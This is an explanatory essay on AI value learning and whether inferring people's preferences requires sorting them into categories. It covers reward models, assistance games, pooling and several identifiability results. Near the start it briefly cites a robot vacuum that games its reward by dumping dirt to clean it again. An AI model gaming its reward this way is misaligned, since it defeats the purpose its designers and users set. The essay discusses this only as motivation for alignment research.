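# Whether value learning can avoid imposing categories on the people it models

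## What value learning is, and what it means to impose a category

Value learning is the attempt to have an artificial intelligence (AI) system infer what people want or care about from evidence such as their choices, ratings and words, and then act on the result. It belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave in accordance with human intentions or values. People have long struggled to write down what they want in a form that a machine can pursue. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a robot vacuum cleaner earns points for cleaning up dirt. Its best strategy is to repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. Value learning might avoid such mistakes by having the machine learn the goal from the people it serves.

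Learning about people involves generalizing about them. A system that has seen only a few of someone's choices must infer the rest, and an obvious source of evidence is other people who seem similar. This raises the questions of whether any such system must sort people into kinds, and whether the sorting leads to manipulation or to paternalism, which means restricting people's choices for their own good. The answers depend on how value learning works and on what "category" means.

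### How a system can learn what someone wants

Reinforcement learning trains a program, by trial and error, to favor actions that earn a higher total of a numerical score, called the reward. Ordinarily a programmer writes the reward function, the rule that assigns the score. Inverse reinforcement learning instead takes someone's behavior and looks for a reward function that would make that behavior the best choice. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) found that many reward functions fit the same behavior. A reward of zero for everything, for example, fits any behavior. To pick one function, they had to add a rule of thumb, which was to choose the one under which the observed behavior outscores the alternatives by the most.

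A second method is to learn from people's comparisons. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a computer game, and asked which they preferred. One neural network, called a reward model, learned to assign scores that fit their answers, and a second network learned to act so as to earn high scores. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, a movement for which nobody had written a reward function. Chatbot developers apply the same technique to pairs of written answers and call it reinforcement learning from human feedback.

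The standard reward model, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, comes from the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B as the logistic function of the difference in their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose A has a score of 2 and B a score of 1. For this difference of 1, the formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73, so a rater should pick A about 73 times in 100. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. Only the difference matters, so scores of 12 and 11 also give 0.73. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings estimates the chance that one player beats the other.

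The formula doesn't account for who is choosing. If 60 of 100 raters always want a short answer and 40 always want a detailed one, a single reward model fitted to their choices will score the short answer about 0.4 higher, which represents a mild preference that none of them has. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a further complication, in which medical experts ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon and tend to like them, while untrained users ask other questions and get other answers. A reward model without information about expertise can then attribute preferences to features of the answers when they are due to differences between the users. Personalized reward models, which score answers differently for different users, are one response.

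The third method is the assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what that reward is. The robot starts with a probability for each candidate reward function and revises the probabilities as it watches the human act. As it learns, it should get better at serving the person, rather than, for example, adopting the person's desire for coffee as its own.

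In one example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person wants some mixture of paperclips and staples, and a number θ between 0 and 1 gives the weight she puts on paperclips. She first makes two items, in any combination, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose her θ is 0.52 and the robot starts by treating every θ as equally probable. If she acts as though she were alone, she makes two paperclips. The robot infers that θ is above 0.5, with an average of 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 46.8 to her. If she had made one of each, a robot that read this as a sign of near-indifference would have made 50 of each, worth 50 to her. She does better by giving up a little value at the start to teach the robot, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that acting optimally in isolation is not always the best way to instruct such a robot.

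For years researchers could solve assistance games only in toy settings. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) developed an assistant that helps a player build a house in Minecraft without being told which of roughly 10^400 possible designs the player wants. In simulation, a model of a human player completed 71% of the house with about 200 building actions when working alone, and 80% with about 158 when working with the assistant. Real players also needed fewer actions with the assistant, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. When the assistant built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the rest. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games. Over many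 rounds, the pair's average payoff approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best joint strategy would have earned. They also prove that, under standard assumptions about computation, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction.

In all of these games, someone decides beforehand what the human could want. The Minecraft goals come from a dataset of houses. In the block-building example of *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the possible goals are two target shapes. The assistant is uncertain which of the possible goals the person has, but it cannot learn that the person wants something else.

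### What researchers mean by "values"

Each of these methods replaces what people care about with a reward or a preference, which a program can calculate with. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined how often researchers say what they take values to be. They collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite four highly cited papers, and kept the 94 in which value alignment was a central concern. Two readers scored each paper. Of the 94 papers, 79% neither define nor describe values, and 82% use preferences as a stand-in for values, while 9% start from principles. Some 91% do not say which group's values they mean.

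Three of the four starting papers have human preferences or human feedback in their titles, so searching their citations was likely to turn up preference-based methods. The readers agreed in about 86% of cases on whether a paper works from preferences or principles, and in 75% on whether it defines value. They agreed only 51% of the time on whether a paper treats values as fixed or changing, so the finding that 53% treat them as fixed is not very reliable. The main result is still plausible. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, a separate review of 172 articles, starts from the same complaint about imprecise use of the term.

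Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that the substitution matters because people construct their preferences from reasons and values. A preference is the result of deliberation, and two people can reach the same one through different reasoning.

Suppose an employer gives its staff an AI assistant that sorts messages, drafts replies and arranges meetings. One employee, Ana, ignores work messages from Friday evening to Saturday evening every week because of a promise she made to her late father, which she has never mentioned at work. The assistant could infer from its records that Ana is religious and keeps the Sabbath, or that she is burned out. Either explanation predicts almost perfectly that a message sent at nine on Friday night will go unread for a day, but neither is her reason. The mistake becomes apparent only when the assistant acts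 on the explanation outside those hours. It may decline meetings on holidays she doesn't observe because it has classed her as religious, or steer a project she wanted to a colleague because it has classed her as burned out.

More observation of the same kind would not necessarily correct this. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function and a "planner" that turns the reward into behavior, with whatever biases and errors the person has. Even if an observer could predict the person's behavior perfectly, any reward function would fit that behavior when paired with some planner. Preferring the simplest explanation does not help either. Someone who pursues a goal competently would act the same way as someone who has the opposite goal and always chooses the worst action for achieving it,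 and the two descriptions are about equally complex. An observer can choose between them only by making what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, such as which actions count as mistakes, and behavior alone cannot supply these.

The proof concerns what is possible in principle, not how often a sensibly designed system would go wrong. The assistant could also ask Ana, but treating her answer as a true report of her reasons is already an assumption, though a good one, of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann have in mind.

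### Four senses of "category"

A category, in the broad sense, is a description that applies to many people and that a system uses to draw conclusions about one of them. "Categorizing" can mean at least four different practices, and an argument that holds for one may not hold for another.

The most familiar way to impose a category is to place someone in a named group, such as "religious" or "burned out". These labels are crude, but Ana could read them and say that they are wrong.

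A clustering algorithm groups users whose records look alike, and the groups need not have names. Ana may be placed with several thousand people who are inactive on Friday nights, some of whom are religiously observant, some of whom have small children, and some of whom are out hiking. Nobody designed the group, and its members may have nothing else in common. Ana would find it hard to object to her membership, because there is no claim about her to deny.

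A learned scale, such as the weight θ in the paperclip example, doesn't put a person at 0.52 in any category. An assistant might likewise give Ana 0.8 on a scale of how much she keeps work out of her private life. This describes her more finely than a label would, but it still compares her with everyone else on a single dimension, and the system uses her score to infer how to treat her in other ways.

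All three depend on the choice of which features count. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar explicitly assume that a reward model can work on texts it has never scored only if some set of underlying features captures everything about the texts that affects people's rewards. The model cannot learn anything the set omits, however many comparisons it is given. The person who wants paperclips and staples may also care about the noise of the machine, but no value of θ can express that. If Ana's assistant records only senders, times and delays, it cannot represent a promise to her father as a promise, whatever labels or scales it uses. The choice of features determines which categories are possible, though strictly speaking it is not itself a category that Ana falls under.

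### From having a category to imposing one

We can infer little about how a system treats a person from the fact that it contains a category. Ana's assistant might hold a high probability in its user model (whatever it represents about her in particular) that she is religious, and never use that estimate. She might reasonably object on grounds of privacy, but the estimate has not yet changed how the assistant treats her.

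Acting on the category is a further step, and it isn't always harmful. If an assistant wrongly assumes Ana is religious and so holds her messages until Saturday evening, it still does exactly what she would have asked for.

The problem is worse when the person has no say. Ana may be unable to find out how the assistant has classified her, or unable to change it if she does. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, gives a more serious case. Predictive policing systems learn from biased arrest records, and the communities they affect most have the least opportunity to correct them. Imposing a category means treating someone according to a category that they did not choose and cannot readily see, correct or replace. An assistant that guesses wrong about Ana has therefore made an error, but has not imposed a category on her,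 if she can fix the guess in a minute.

Finally, a system may change the person to fit the category. If the assistant treats Ana as burned out by giving her lighter work and sending her articles about exhaustion, she may come to see herself that way. The assistant's predictions would then improve, although it had learned nothing more about her. The philosopher Ian Hacking uses the term "looping effect" for a wider class of cases, in which people change in response to a classification and the classification must then change too.

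So proving that every learning system has categories would not by itself prove that every learning system imposes them. Much of the disagreement is about how far having categories leads to imposing them, and there are four main positions. The first is that a system cannot learn about people without categories, so designers can only choose them well and keep them open to correction. The second is that a system with enough evidence about each person can describe them individually and need not assign anyone to a kind. The third is that a system can help people without modeling their values at all, for example by widening the options open to them or, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose, by following the norms that suit its role as an assistant. The fourth, found in writings on what its proponents call live theory, is that a system can respond to a particular person in a particular context without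 any fixed representation of who that person is.

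## The case that learning cannot do without categories

The best arguments that learning about people requires categories are mathematical. They start from the fact that a record of what people have done does not, by itself, determine what to expect of them next.

### Similarity depends on which features count

Suppose the assistant has no prior view about which people are alike among Ana and her three colleagues, Ben, Chloe and Dev. It could measure how similar two people are by counting the groups they both belong to, such as parents or people who ignore messages on Friday nights. But if no group matters more than any other, every possible set of these four people counts as a group, including the set of just Ana and Dev. Ana and Ben are then together in four sets: the two alone, the two with Chloe, the two with Dev, and all four people. Every other pair also shares four sets, so by this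 measure all pairs are equally similar.

This is the ugly duckling theorem, which Satosi Watanabe derived in 1969. The name comes from Andersen's story, because by this count a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other. *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (Imafuku, 2025) restates the general result that any two of n things share 2^(n−2) groups. Collecting more facts about the four colleagues would supply descriptions for more of the groups, but it would not change the count, which already includes all 16.

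Quine (1969) reached a similar difficulty from philosophy. He thought hardly any notion was more fundamental than similarity, but found that defining it as having more properties in common leaves open what counts as a property. Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, classed his theorem with a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Call an emerald "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two descriptions predict different colors for emeralds first examined after that date. Ana's record is ambiguous in the same way. It fits both "ignores messages on Friday nights" and "ignores messages on Friday nights until the end of this year and answers them afterwards". The assistant will predict that she keeps ignoring them next year only if it already favors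 the first kind of description.

The usual response to the ugly duckling theorem is to count some properties more than others. David Lewis, quoted in *Two Conceptions of Similarity*, distinguished "abundant" properties, which can be as contrived as one likes, from "sparse" ones, which make the things that share them similar. A raven and a writing desk both belong to the class of ravens and writing desks, but this doesn't make them alike. Imafuku gives a mathematical version, in which a grouping counts for more if a shorter computer program can generate it, so some pairs are more similar than others. As the weights become more equal, these differences shrink, and in the limit all pairs are equally similar, as in the ugly duckling theorem.

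The counting itself can't produce these weights. For Ana's assistant, they come from its designers' view of what matters at work. But the resulting groups still depend on facts about people. If the designers choose to record working hours and ignore shoe size, who resembles whom depends on the hours people actually keep.

The no-free-lunch theorems extend the argument about similarity to prediction. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved that for any two learning algorithms, each predicts unseen cases better than the other on equally many possible patterns, in a certain sense. This holds even when one algorithm picks whichever method did best on test data and the other picks whichever did worst. An algorithm's success therefore depends on assumptions that suit the world. The theorem treats all patterns alike, including those in which Ana's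 past has no bearing on her future, so some algorithms can still do better than others in practice. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, object that the skeptical reading treats algorithms as working from data alone, when many standard algorithms also take an explicit model that the user chooses for each application. The assumptions are still necessary, but people can read and argue about them.

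### Borrowing evidence from other people

With little data about one person, the obvious assumption is that she is somewhat like everyone else. Suppose the assistant drafts Ana's replies and has to guess how long she likes them to be. Across the whole staff, people's preferred lengths average 120 words. The first four drafts that Ana edited came out at an average of 60 words, but her edits vary from message to message, so some of the difference may be chance. If people's preferences and the variation in each person's edits both follow normal distributions, the estimate with the lowest expected squared error is a weighted average:

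estimate = w × (Ana's average) + (1 − w) × (group average), where w = n / (n + s)

Here n is the number of observations of Ana, and s is the noise variance (how much one person's edits vary around her own preference) divided by the variance between people. Suppose the noise variance is four times the variance between people, so s is 4. Four observations then get a weight of 4 / (4 + 4) = 0.5, the group average gets the rest, and the estimate is 90 words. After 36 observations with the same average, the weight is 36 / 40 = 0.9 and the estimate is 66 words. With no observations, Ana gets the group average of 120 words, as anyone else would.

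Pooling, which means using evidence about other people to estimate what is unknown about one person, makes a large difference early on. With s at 4 and four observations, using only Ana's own edits gives the same expected squared error as ignoring them and using the group average. Combining the two cuts that error in half. With 36 observations, pooling reduces the error by only a tenth compared with using her edits alone. A designer who refuses to pool, in order to treat each person as an individual, makes the assistant considerably worse for most new users.

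Pooling works best for the staff on average, but it makes estimates less accurate for those with the most unusual preferences. With the same numbers, it increases the expected error after four observations for anyone whose preference is more than about 1.7 standard deviations from the group average, which is about one person in twelve if preferences are normally distributed.

The choice of group also affects how much weight a person's own behavior gets. Suppose the assistant has classed Ana as burned out and compares her only with other employees in that class, whose preferences have a quarter of the variance. Then s rises from 4 to 16, her four edits get a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.5, and it takes 144 observations to reach 0.9. The estimate improves if she really is burned out, but if she isn't, the assistant starts from the wrong average and takes longer to correct it.

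### Separating what people want from how they err

The pooling formula assumes that Ana's edits scatter evenly around what she wants. If she always leaves replies longer than she would like because she has no time to shorten them, more edits only give a more precise estimate of the wrong number. To correct for this, the assistant would have to know what kind of mistake she makes. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that it cannot work this out from her behavior, even with a preference for simple explanations.

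The proof relies on three absurd explanations that fit anyone's behavior. In the first, Ana wants nothing, and her planner (the process that turns wants into actions) would produce the same behavior whatever she wanted. In the second, she wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and succeeds. In the third, she wants the opposite of what she does, and fails every time. Each explanation takes little more to write down than a description of her behavior does. Any explanation that fits must contain at least as much information as that description, because it determines her behavior. The absurd explanations are therefore among the simplest.

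A sensible account of a person's wants and errors seems to need much more detail than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, affect what they will pay for goods. A sensible account has to specify how strong such effects are, including why this one seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the sensible account is more complex than the absurd ones. The results they do prove assume that complexity is measured in a reasonable programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible account is the shortest, but they would already have to know which account is sensible.

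More observation cannot remove this ambiguity, but it can reduce ordinary uncertainty about rewards. According to the review of earlier work in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an observer who assumes a particular model of behavior can narrow down the possible rewards by combining evidence from several environments. But even a known model may not be enough. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) considers people whose impatience does not follow the exponential rule economists usually assume, such as those who care a great deal about getting something today instead of tomorrow but little about day 30 versus day 31. It proves that their behavior does not reveal enough about their preferences to identify the best course of action for them.

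How much an observer can infer also depends on the model it assumes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) considers someone who is still learning which actions serve her best. If the observer assumes only that she will eventually do about as well as she could have, it can find her favorite action in each situation but not, in general, how she ranks the others. If it assumes that she picks better actions more often in a specific mathematical pattern, it can estimate her whole reward function, though the error depends on how often she visits each situation.

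People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not get from observation. A defender of the first position can go further and say that the assistant can interpret Ana's behavior only by treating her as a member of a category, human beings with the usual human weaknesses. But people do not share all of these assumptions. In research that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behavior. An assistant with one standard account of human error would therefore explain some people's behavior in terms they would reject.

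An assistant might learn more by doing something and seeing how the person reacts. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this with simulated users who learn by repeatedly choosing among options, each with a fixed probability of success. The observer sees only the choices. Suppose one user overlooks half of her successes, so that options that succeed 80% and 60% of the time look to her like 40% and 30%. An unbiased user whose options really succeed 40% and 30% of the time would make the same choices with the same probabilities. The observer therefore cannot tell the two users apart, however long it watches. In simulations of up to 800 choices, all three classification methods that Biechy and colleagues tried were right half the time, no better than chance.

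Intervention works for a different bias, confirmation bias. In their model, the more confident a user already is in an option, the more likely she is to disregard its failures. The observer can make an option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user then gives up on it, while a biased user tends to keep choosing it. In the simulations, this separated the two types almost completely in 16 rounds. It took 27 rounds when the observer could interfere only after the user had chosen the option herself, but this version forced 40% fewer failures on an unbiased user.

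Forced failures reveal nothing about the user who overlooks half of her successes, because she notices failures as well as anyone does. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether observation alone could reveal confirmation bias. They did not test people, and they point out that 16 consecutive failures would drive real users away. They also say that systems should never fabricate outcomes. The guarantee holds only for the biases in the model, which contains two types of user, biased and unbiased. Intervention can settle some questions that observation cannot, but someone still has to specify beforehand what could be wrong with the user.

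### When nobody knows who said what

So far, each observed behavior has been linked to a known person. Much of the data for training chatbots consists of comparisons from many raters, with no record of who made which. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) asked whether such data are enough to find the best single policy. A policy is a rule for choosing answers, and the best one gives users the highest average reward without moving too far from the original model. They divided users into types, each with its own reward function.

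In one of their examples, 90% of users slightly prefer answer B to answer A, scoring B at 1 and A at 0.5. The other 10% find B offensive and score it −10, against 0.5 for A. A's average reward is 0.6 higher, but the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that raters will pick B about 56% of the time. Raters would also pick B about 56% of the time in a second population where everyone scored B 0.24 higher than A, and there B would have the higher average reward. A method that receives only anonymous comparisons between A and B cannot distinguish the two populations, so it cannot determine which answer has the higher average reward.

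Shirali and colleagues prove this for any case with at least two answers, at least two types of user and a model in which choice probabilities vary continuously with reward. In one version of the proof, the group that cares about the question shrinks while its preferences strengthen in proportion, and everyone else is indifferent. The average reward stays the same, but the comparisons approach an even split, as they would if the small group had the opposite preference.

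Standard training nonetheless produces a ranking. It orders answers by how likely a random rater is to prefer them to a randomly drawn alternative, a rule known in voting theory as the Borda count. Suppose a third of users strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest mildly prefer medium ones. The Borda count favors medium summaries, although long and short ones both have a higher average reward.

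The missing information is about the raters, and a little of it can distinguish the two populations. If each rater compares A and B twice, both judgments will favor B about 35% of the time in the divided population, but only 31% in the uniform one, because people who find B offensive reject it both times. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of judgments by the same person to estimate how much preferences vary and correct the standard training method accordingly. The result only approximates the best policy, but the method doesn't require identifying anyone's type.

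They use richer data to recover the best policy exactly, assuming a finite set of equally common types and collecting a judgment from every type on every comparison. Given unlimited data of this kind, training only on the comparisons where all types agree leads to the best policy. In a test with three simulated types, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts, this method raised how often the reward model agreed with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%. They prove that with more than three types, no method that trains the policy directly on the comparisons can both reach the best policy and use the cases where types disagree. A developer could instead train a separate reward model for each type and average them, which uses all the data but takes more computation.

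The finite set of types does not prove the first position's claim that learning requires a list of kinds, because it is an assumption of the exact remedy and the impossibility proof does not need it. Shirali and colleagues group individuals for the practical reason that learning a reward function for each person at scale would take too much data. Pooling has the same justification.

### Whether a learner needs kinds of people

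None of these proofs requires a system to sort people into named groups or into clusters with boundaries. The ugly duckling theorem requires weights on features, but weights can produce degrees of resemblance without dividing lines. In the example of Ana's replies, the pooling formula needs one average and one ratio for the entire staff. The assumptions about human error that Armstrong and Mindermann call for could in principle be the same for everyone. The impossibility proof about anonymous comparisons allows a "type" to have one member, and linking judgments by the same rater helps because it lets the system tell individuals apart.

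The position does hold for categories in the broad sense, which includes shared scales. A system can score answers with reward bases, a small set of scoring functions that all users share, and weight them differently for each user. Such a system doesn't sort people into kinds, but it still describes everyone on the same few scales. (Whether language models form discrete kinds anyway is an empirical question that cannot be settled by these proofs.) But defining categories this broadly makes the conclusion easier to reach and less alarming. The definition covers even the assumption that a new employee will want replies of about 120 words, and few people would call that an imposition if they could change it by editing a few drafts.

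Much therefore depends on whether an assumption loses influence as evidence about the person comes in. When s is 4, the group average has half the weight after four observations, a tenth after 36 and a hundredth after 396. Starting probabilities also lose influence, unless they are zero. The designers of an assistance game in effect assign a probability of zero to any goal they leave out.

Other assumptions continue to matter however much data the system collects. One is the choice of features. If the assistant records only senders, times and delays, it will learn nothing about Ana's promise to her father from a thousand more Fridays. Another is the assumption about how her behavior relates to her wants. A system that serves many people with one policy also needs a rule for combining their interests. Shirali and colleagues use the average, but they regard the choice as social and political,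 and mention that a policymaker might prefer to give disadvantaged people more weight.

A defender of the first position could add that the group average loses weight more slowly than the formula suggests, because n counts only relevant observations. After four years the assistant has seen Ana ignore messages on about 200 Friday nights, but if nobody has ever invited her to a meeting on a religious holiday, n for that decision is zero and the assistant must rely on data about other people. To treat Friday nights as evidence about holidays, it needs a way to judge which situations are alike, and the ugly duckling theorem applies to situations as much as to people. People also change, and if only Ana's last 36 edits reflect what she wants now, the group average keeps a tenth of the weight for as long as she uses the assistant.

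This is a strong argument against an assistant that only watches. It is weaker against one that can ask, because a direct answer is usually much less noisy than an observed choice. Suppose the variance of the noise in an answer is a quarter of the variance between people, so that s is 0.25. A single answer then gets a weight of 1 / 1.25 = 0.8, as much as 16 observed choices get when s is 4. The assistant also has to take Ana at her word and have a way to store her answer. It can easily record that she is free on holidays, but if it has no field for reasons, it will lose her explanation about her father.

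## The case for describing each person individually

According to the second position, an assistant must start from assumptions, but these don't have to include categories of people. If the assistant learns enough about Ana to describe her on twenty scales, or in a paragraph of plain English, it doesn't need to decide whether she is religious or burned out. Everyone with the same label gets the same treatment, but two people rarely have the same twenty scores, and their descriptions can become more different as the assistant learns more about each of them.

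### Shared scores and personal weights

The best-known numerical version is low-rank reward modeling, which Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) introduced in *LoRe*. They object that much earlier work on personalization sorts people by demographics, personality or writing style, which overlooks the variation within each group. Their method comes from recommender systems, which predict what someone will like by combining ratings from many people, each of whom has rated a few items.

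An existing reward model first turns a question and an answer into an embedding e, a list of 4,096 numbers that represents the text. A reward basis V, which is the same for all users, turns the embedding into a handful of scores. The user's own weights w then combine these scores into a single reward:

r = eᵀVw

Suppose the basis has two scoring functions, which happen to measure brevity and formality. Draft A scores 2 for brevity and 1 for formality, and draft B scores 1 and 3. If Ana's weights are 0.8 and 0.2, A is worth 1.8 to her and B is worth 1.4, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 60% chance that she picks A. Ben's weights are 0.3 and 0.7, so the drafts are worth 1.3 and 2.4 to him, and the formula gives a 75% chance that he picks B. The system predicts different choices for them without putting either in a group.

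Bose and colleagues learn the basis and the weights together by searching for the values that make many users' recorded choices most probable. For a new user, they keep the basis fixed and fit only her weights. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1, so a basis of five functions leaves only four numbers to learn, and a few comparisons might be enough.

One test used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to chatbots and rated the answers. Bose and colleagues learned the basis from 643 of these people and treated another 643 as new users, with fewer than four comparisons each on average. For these new users, the personalized rewards picked the preferred answer 71% of the time, compared with 61% for a single reward model shared by everyone. For simulated new users with very different tastes, the figures were 93% and 86%.

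A programming error apparently inflated at least some of these figures. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) report that the released code formatted preferred answers as plain text but rejected answers as a list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could recognize the rejected answer by its punctuation. When they fixed the formatting, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the existing reward model that supplies the embeddings. They say private correspondence with Bose and colleagues indicates that the bug also affected the published accuracies.

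Eldagla and colleagues then built their own version, which splits each user's weights into a shared part and a personal part. The weights can be negative, so this version can represent one person disliking what another likes even if the basis has only one scoring function. Setting all the personal parts to zero shows how much they contribute.

The personal parts of the model did not measurably improve its predictions. Eldagla and colleagues studied 200 users from Community Alignment, another dataset of human comparisons, with a median of 225 comparisons each. The existing reward model predicted 64% of unseen choices correctly and the new version 67%, but removing the personal parts changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. They didn't help even for users with at least 200 comparisons. For 60 new users, personal weights were 65.4% accurate after five comparisons and 66.1%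 after 50, while the shared weights were 66.6% accurate. On PRISM, too, a user's own weights predicted her choices about as well as another user's did.

This could have meant that the method cannot detect individual preferences, so Eldagla and colleagues tested it on preferences they had planted. For 60 simulated people who often disagreed, each person's own weights predicted 91% of choices, while one set of weights for everyone predicted 52%. They also planted opposing preferences for two groups in the PRISM data, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method can therefore find strong differences with about as much data per person as PRISM provides. It may miss weaker differences, or ones that the embeddings represent in another way. All the embeddings came from one reward model, which may have discarded much of what distinguishes people because it was built to give each answer a single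 score.

The result still counts against the view that describing people in finer numerical detail is enough. On Community Alignment, the corrected version of LoRe matched 99.5% of the choices it was trained on and about 61% of new ones. A set of weights can fit Ana's past choices almost perfectly and still predict her next one less accurately than assuming she is like everyone else.

### Profiles in plain language

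A written description might capture a person better than a set of numerical weights. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had one language model write a value profile, a short description of what a person appears to value, from some of that person's past ratings. A second model then used the profile to predict the person's other ratings. They trained the second model on half of the people and tested it on the other half. Their six datasets cover subjects such as political opinions, hate speech and moral judgments, though they rely mainly on the four with more than 30,000 ratings.

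They measured how much the profiles, the raw ratings and demographic information each reduced prediction error relative to knowing nothing about the person. The raw ratings helped most. Profiles came second, ahead of demographics on every dataset that included them except a survey of American opinions, where political affiliation was highly informative. On the four large datasets, profiles written by the most capable model achieved over 70% of the error reduction that the ratings did. That percentage is relative to what the second model could extract from the ratings, which may be much less than there is to know about the person.

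A profile has the advantage that Ana can read it. Sorensen and colleagues checked that the predictions follow from the text by giving another language model two profiles and two sets of predictions. It matched them correctly 80% to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset. They leave it to future work to study how well people feel their profiles represent them. They concede that a profile is a guess, because several sets of values may fit the same ratings and the model that writes the profile may choose among them arbitrarily. Given only Ana's Friday nights as evidence, it might write "values religious observance", and a reader could not tell from those words how little evidence supports them.

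After describing people individually, Sorensen and colleagues grouped them to identify common patterns of disagreement, avoid excessive personalization, and reduce the privacy risk of inferring each person's values. From 100 candidate profiles, they chose the two, four or eight that best predicted everyone's ratings when each person was assigned the closest one. Two profiles kept 51% of the useful information for political opinions and 60% for ratings of toxic chatbot answers. In both cases, eight profiles did about as well as a separate profile for each person. In the opinion survey, the groups largely separated liberals from conservatives, although the profiles had not used demographics.

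For these two subjects, describing people individually added little beyond sorting them into eight kinds, at least for these models. The clusters did less well on hate speech and moral judgments, where they kept at least a fifth of the information but much less than individual profiles did. The "raters" in the moral dataset are abstract values, rights and duties, so that result doesn't show that people's moral outlooks are too varied to sort. Only the hate-speech data show real people fitting poorly into a small number of kinds, and Sorensen and colleagues cannot rule out that their algorithm missed the best clusters.

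### A richer vocabulary

Another proposal is to change how a system describes values. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object that preferences mix values with impulse purchases, social pressure and addiction, and that a ranking of options cannot record the reasons behind it. Free text can state a reason, but a language model must then work out what counts as a value and what follows from it.

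Edelman and colleagues call their alternative "thick" models of value, which are structured descriptions that separate lasting values from passing tastes, represent norms that people share, and record why something matters so that a system can apply it in new situations. In one of their examples, an assistant clarifies that a user who asks about health means vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life. A thick model of Ana could represent her promise to her father as a promise, which would make clear that it covers Friday evening to Saturday evening, has no bearing on religious holidays, and gives nobody a reason to lighten her workload.

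Proponents of thick models compare them to a grammar, which restricts what can count as a value but leaves open which values anyone should hold. But someone has to write the grammar. Suppose Ana's colleague Dev cares deeply about beautifully typeset documents, and whoever wrote the grammar classified this as a taste. His assistant may then sacrifice the typesetting whenever time is short, although Dev would rather miss the deadline.

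Edelman and colleagues reply that every method has this problem. There are infinitely many possible comparisons, so anyone who elicits preferences must choose which ones to ask about. The questioner must already have some idea of what integrity is to know that a choice between telling the truth and being kind can reveal it. This is a good argument for making the assumptions explicit, but it also supports the first position's claim that some structure must come before the evidence. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, so there is little evidence yet on how well they work.

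### What a fixed basis leaves out

Exactly the same difficulty as Dev's arises in the mathematics of reward bases. Suppose that drafts differ in brevity, formality and warmth, and that Ana's true weights on these features are (0.6, 0, 0.8). The people who supplied the training data cared about brevity and formality but hardly about warmth, so the basis covers only the first two. Even if the system estimates her weights on those two perfectly, it has (0.6, 0) and no weight for warmth.

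Ana now compares two drafts. The first is one point briefer than the second, equally formal and one point less warm, so their features differ by (1, 0, −1). The first draft's score relative to the second is, for her,

0.6 × 1 + 0 × 0 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.2

and she prefers the second. The model calculates 0.6 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 0.6 and predicts that she will prefer the first.

If Ana keeps choosing the second draft in pairs like this, the system can lower her weight on brevity until it is negative, provided that it allows negative weights. It then predicts her choices in these pairs correctly. But when two equally warm drafts differ by (1, 0, 0), Ana prefers the briefer one by 0.6. The basis represents both pairs as (1, 0), so the system must make the same prediction for both, whatever weights it gives her, and one prediction will be wrong. A thousand more comparisons could help it find a better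 compromise, but not tell the pairs apart. Evidence about Ana reduces the influence of the group average in the pooling formula, but not that of a frozen basis.

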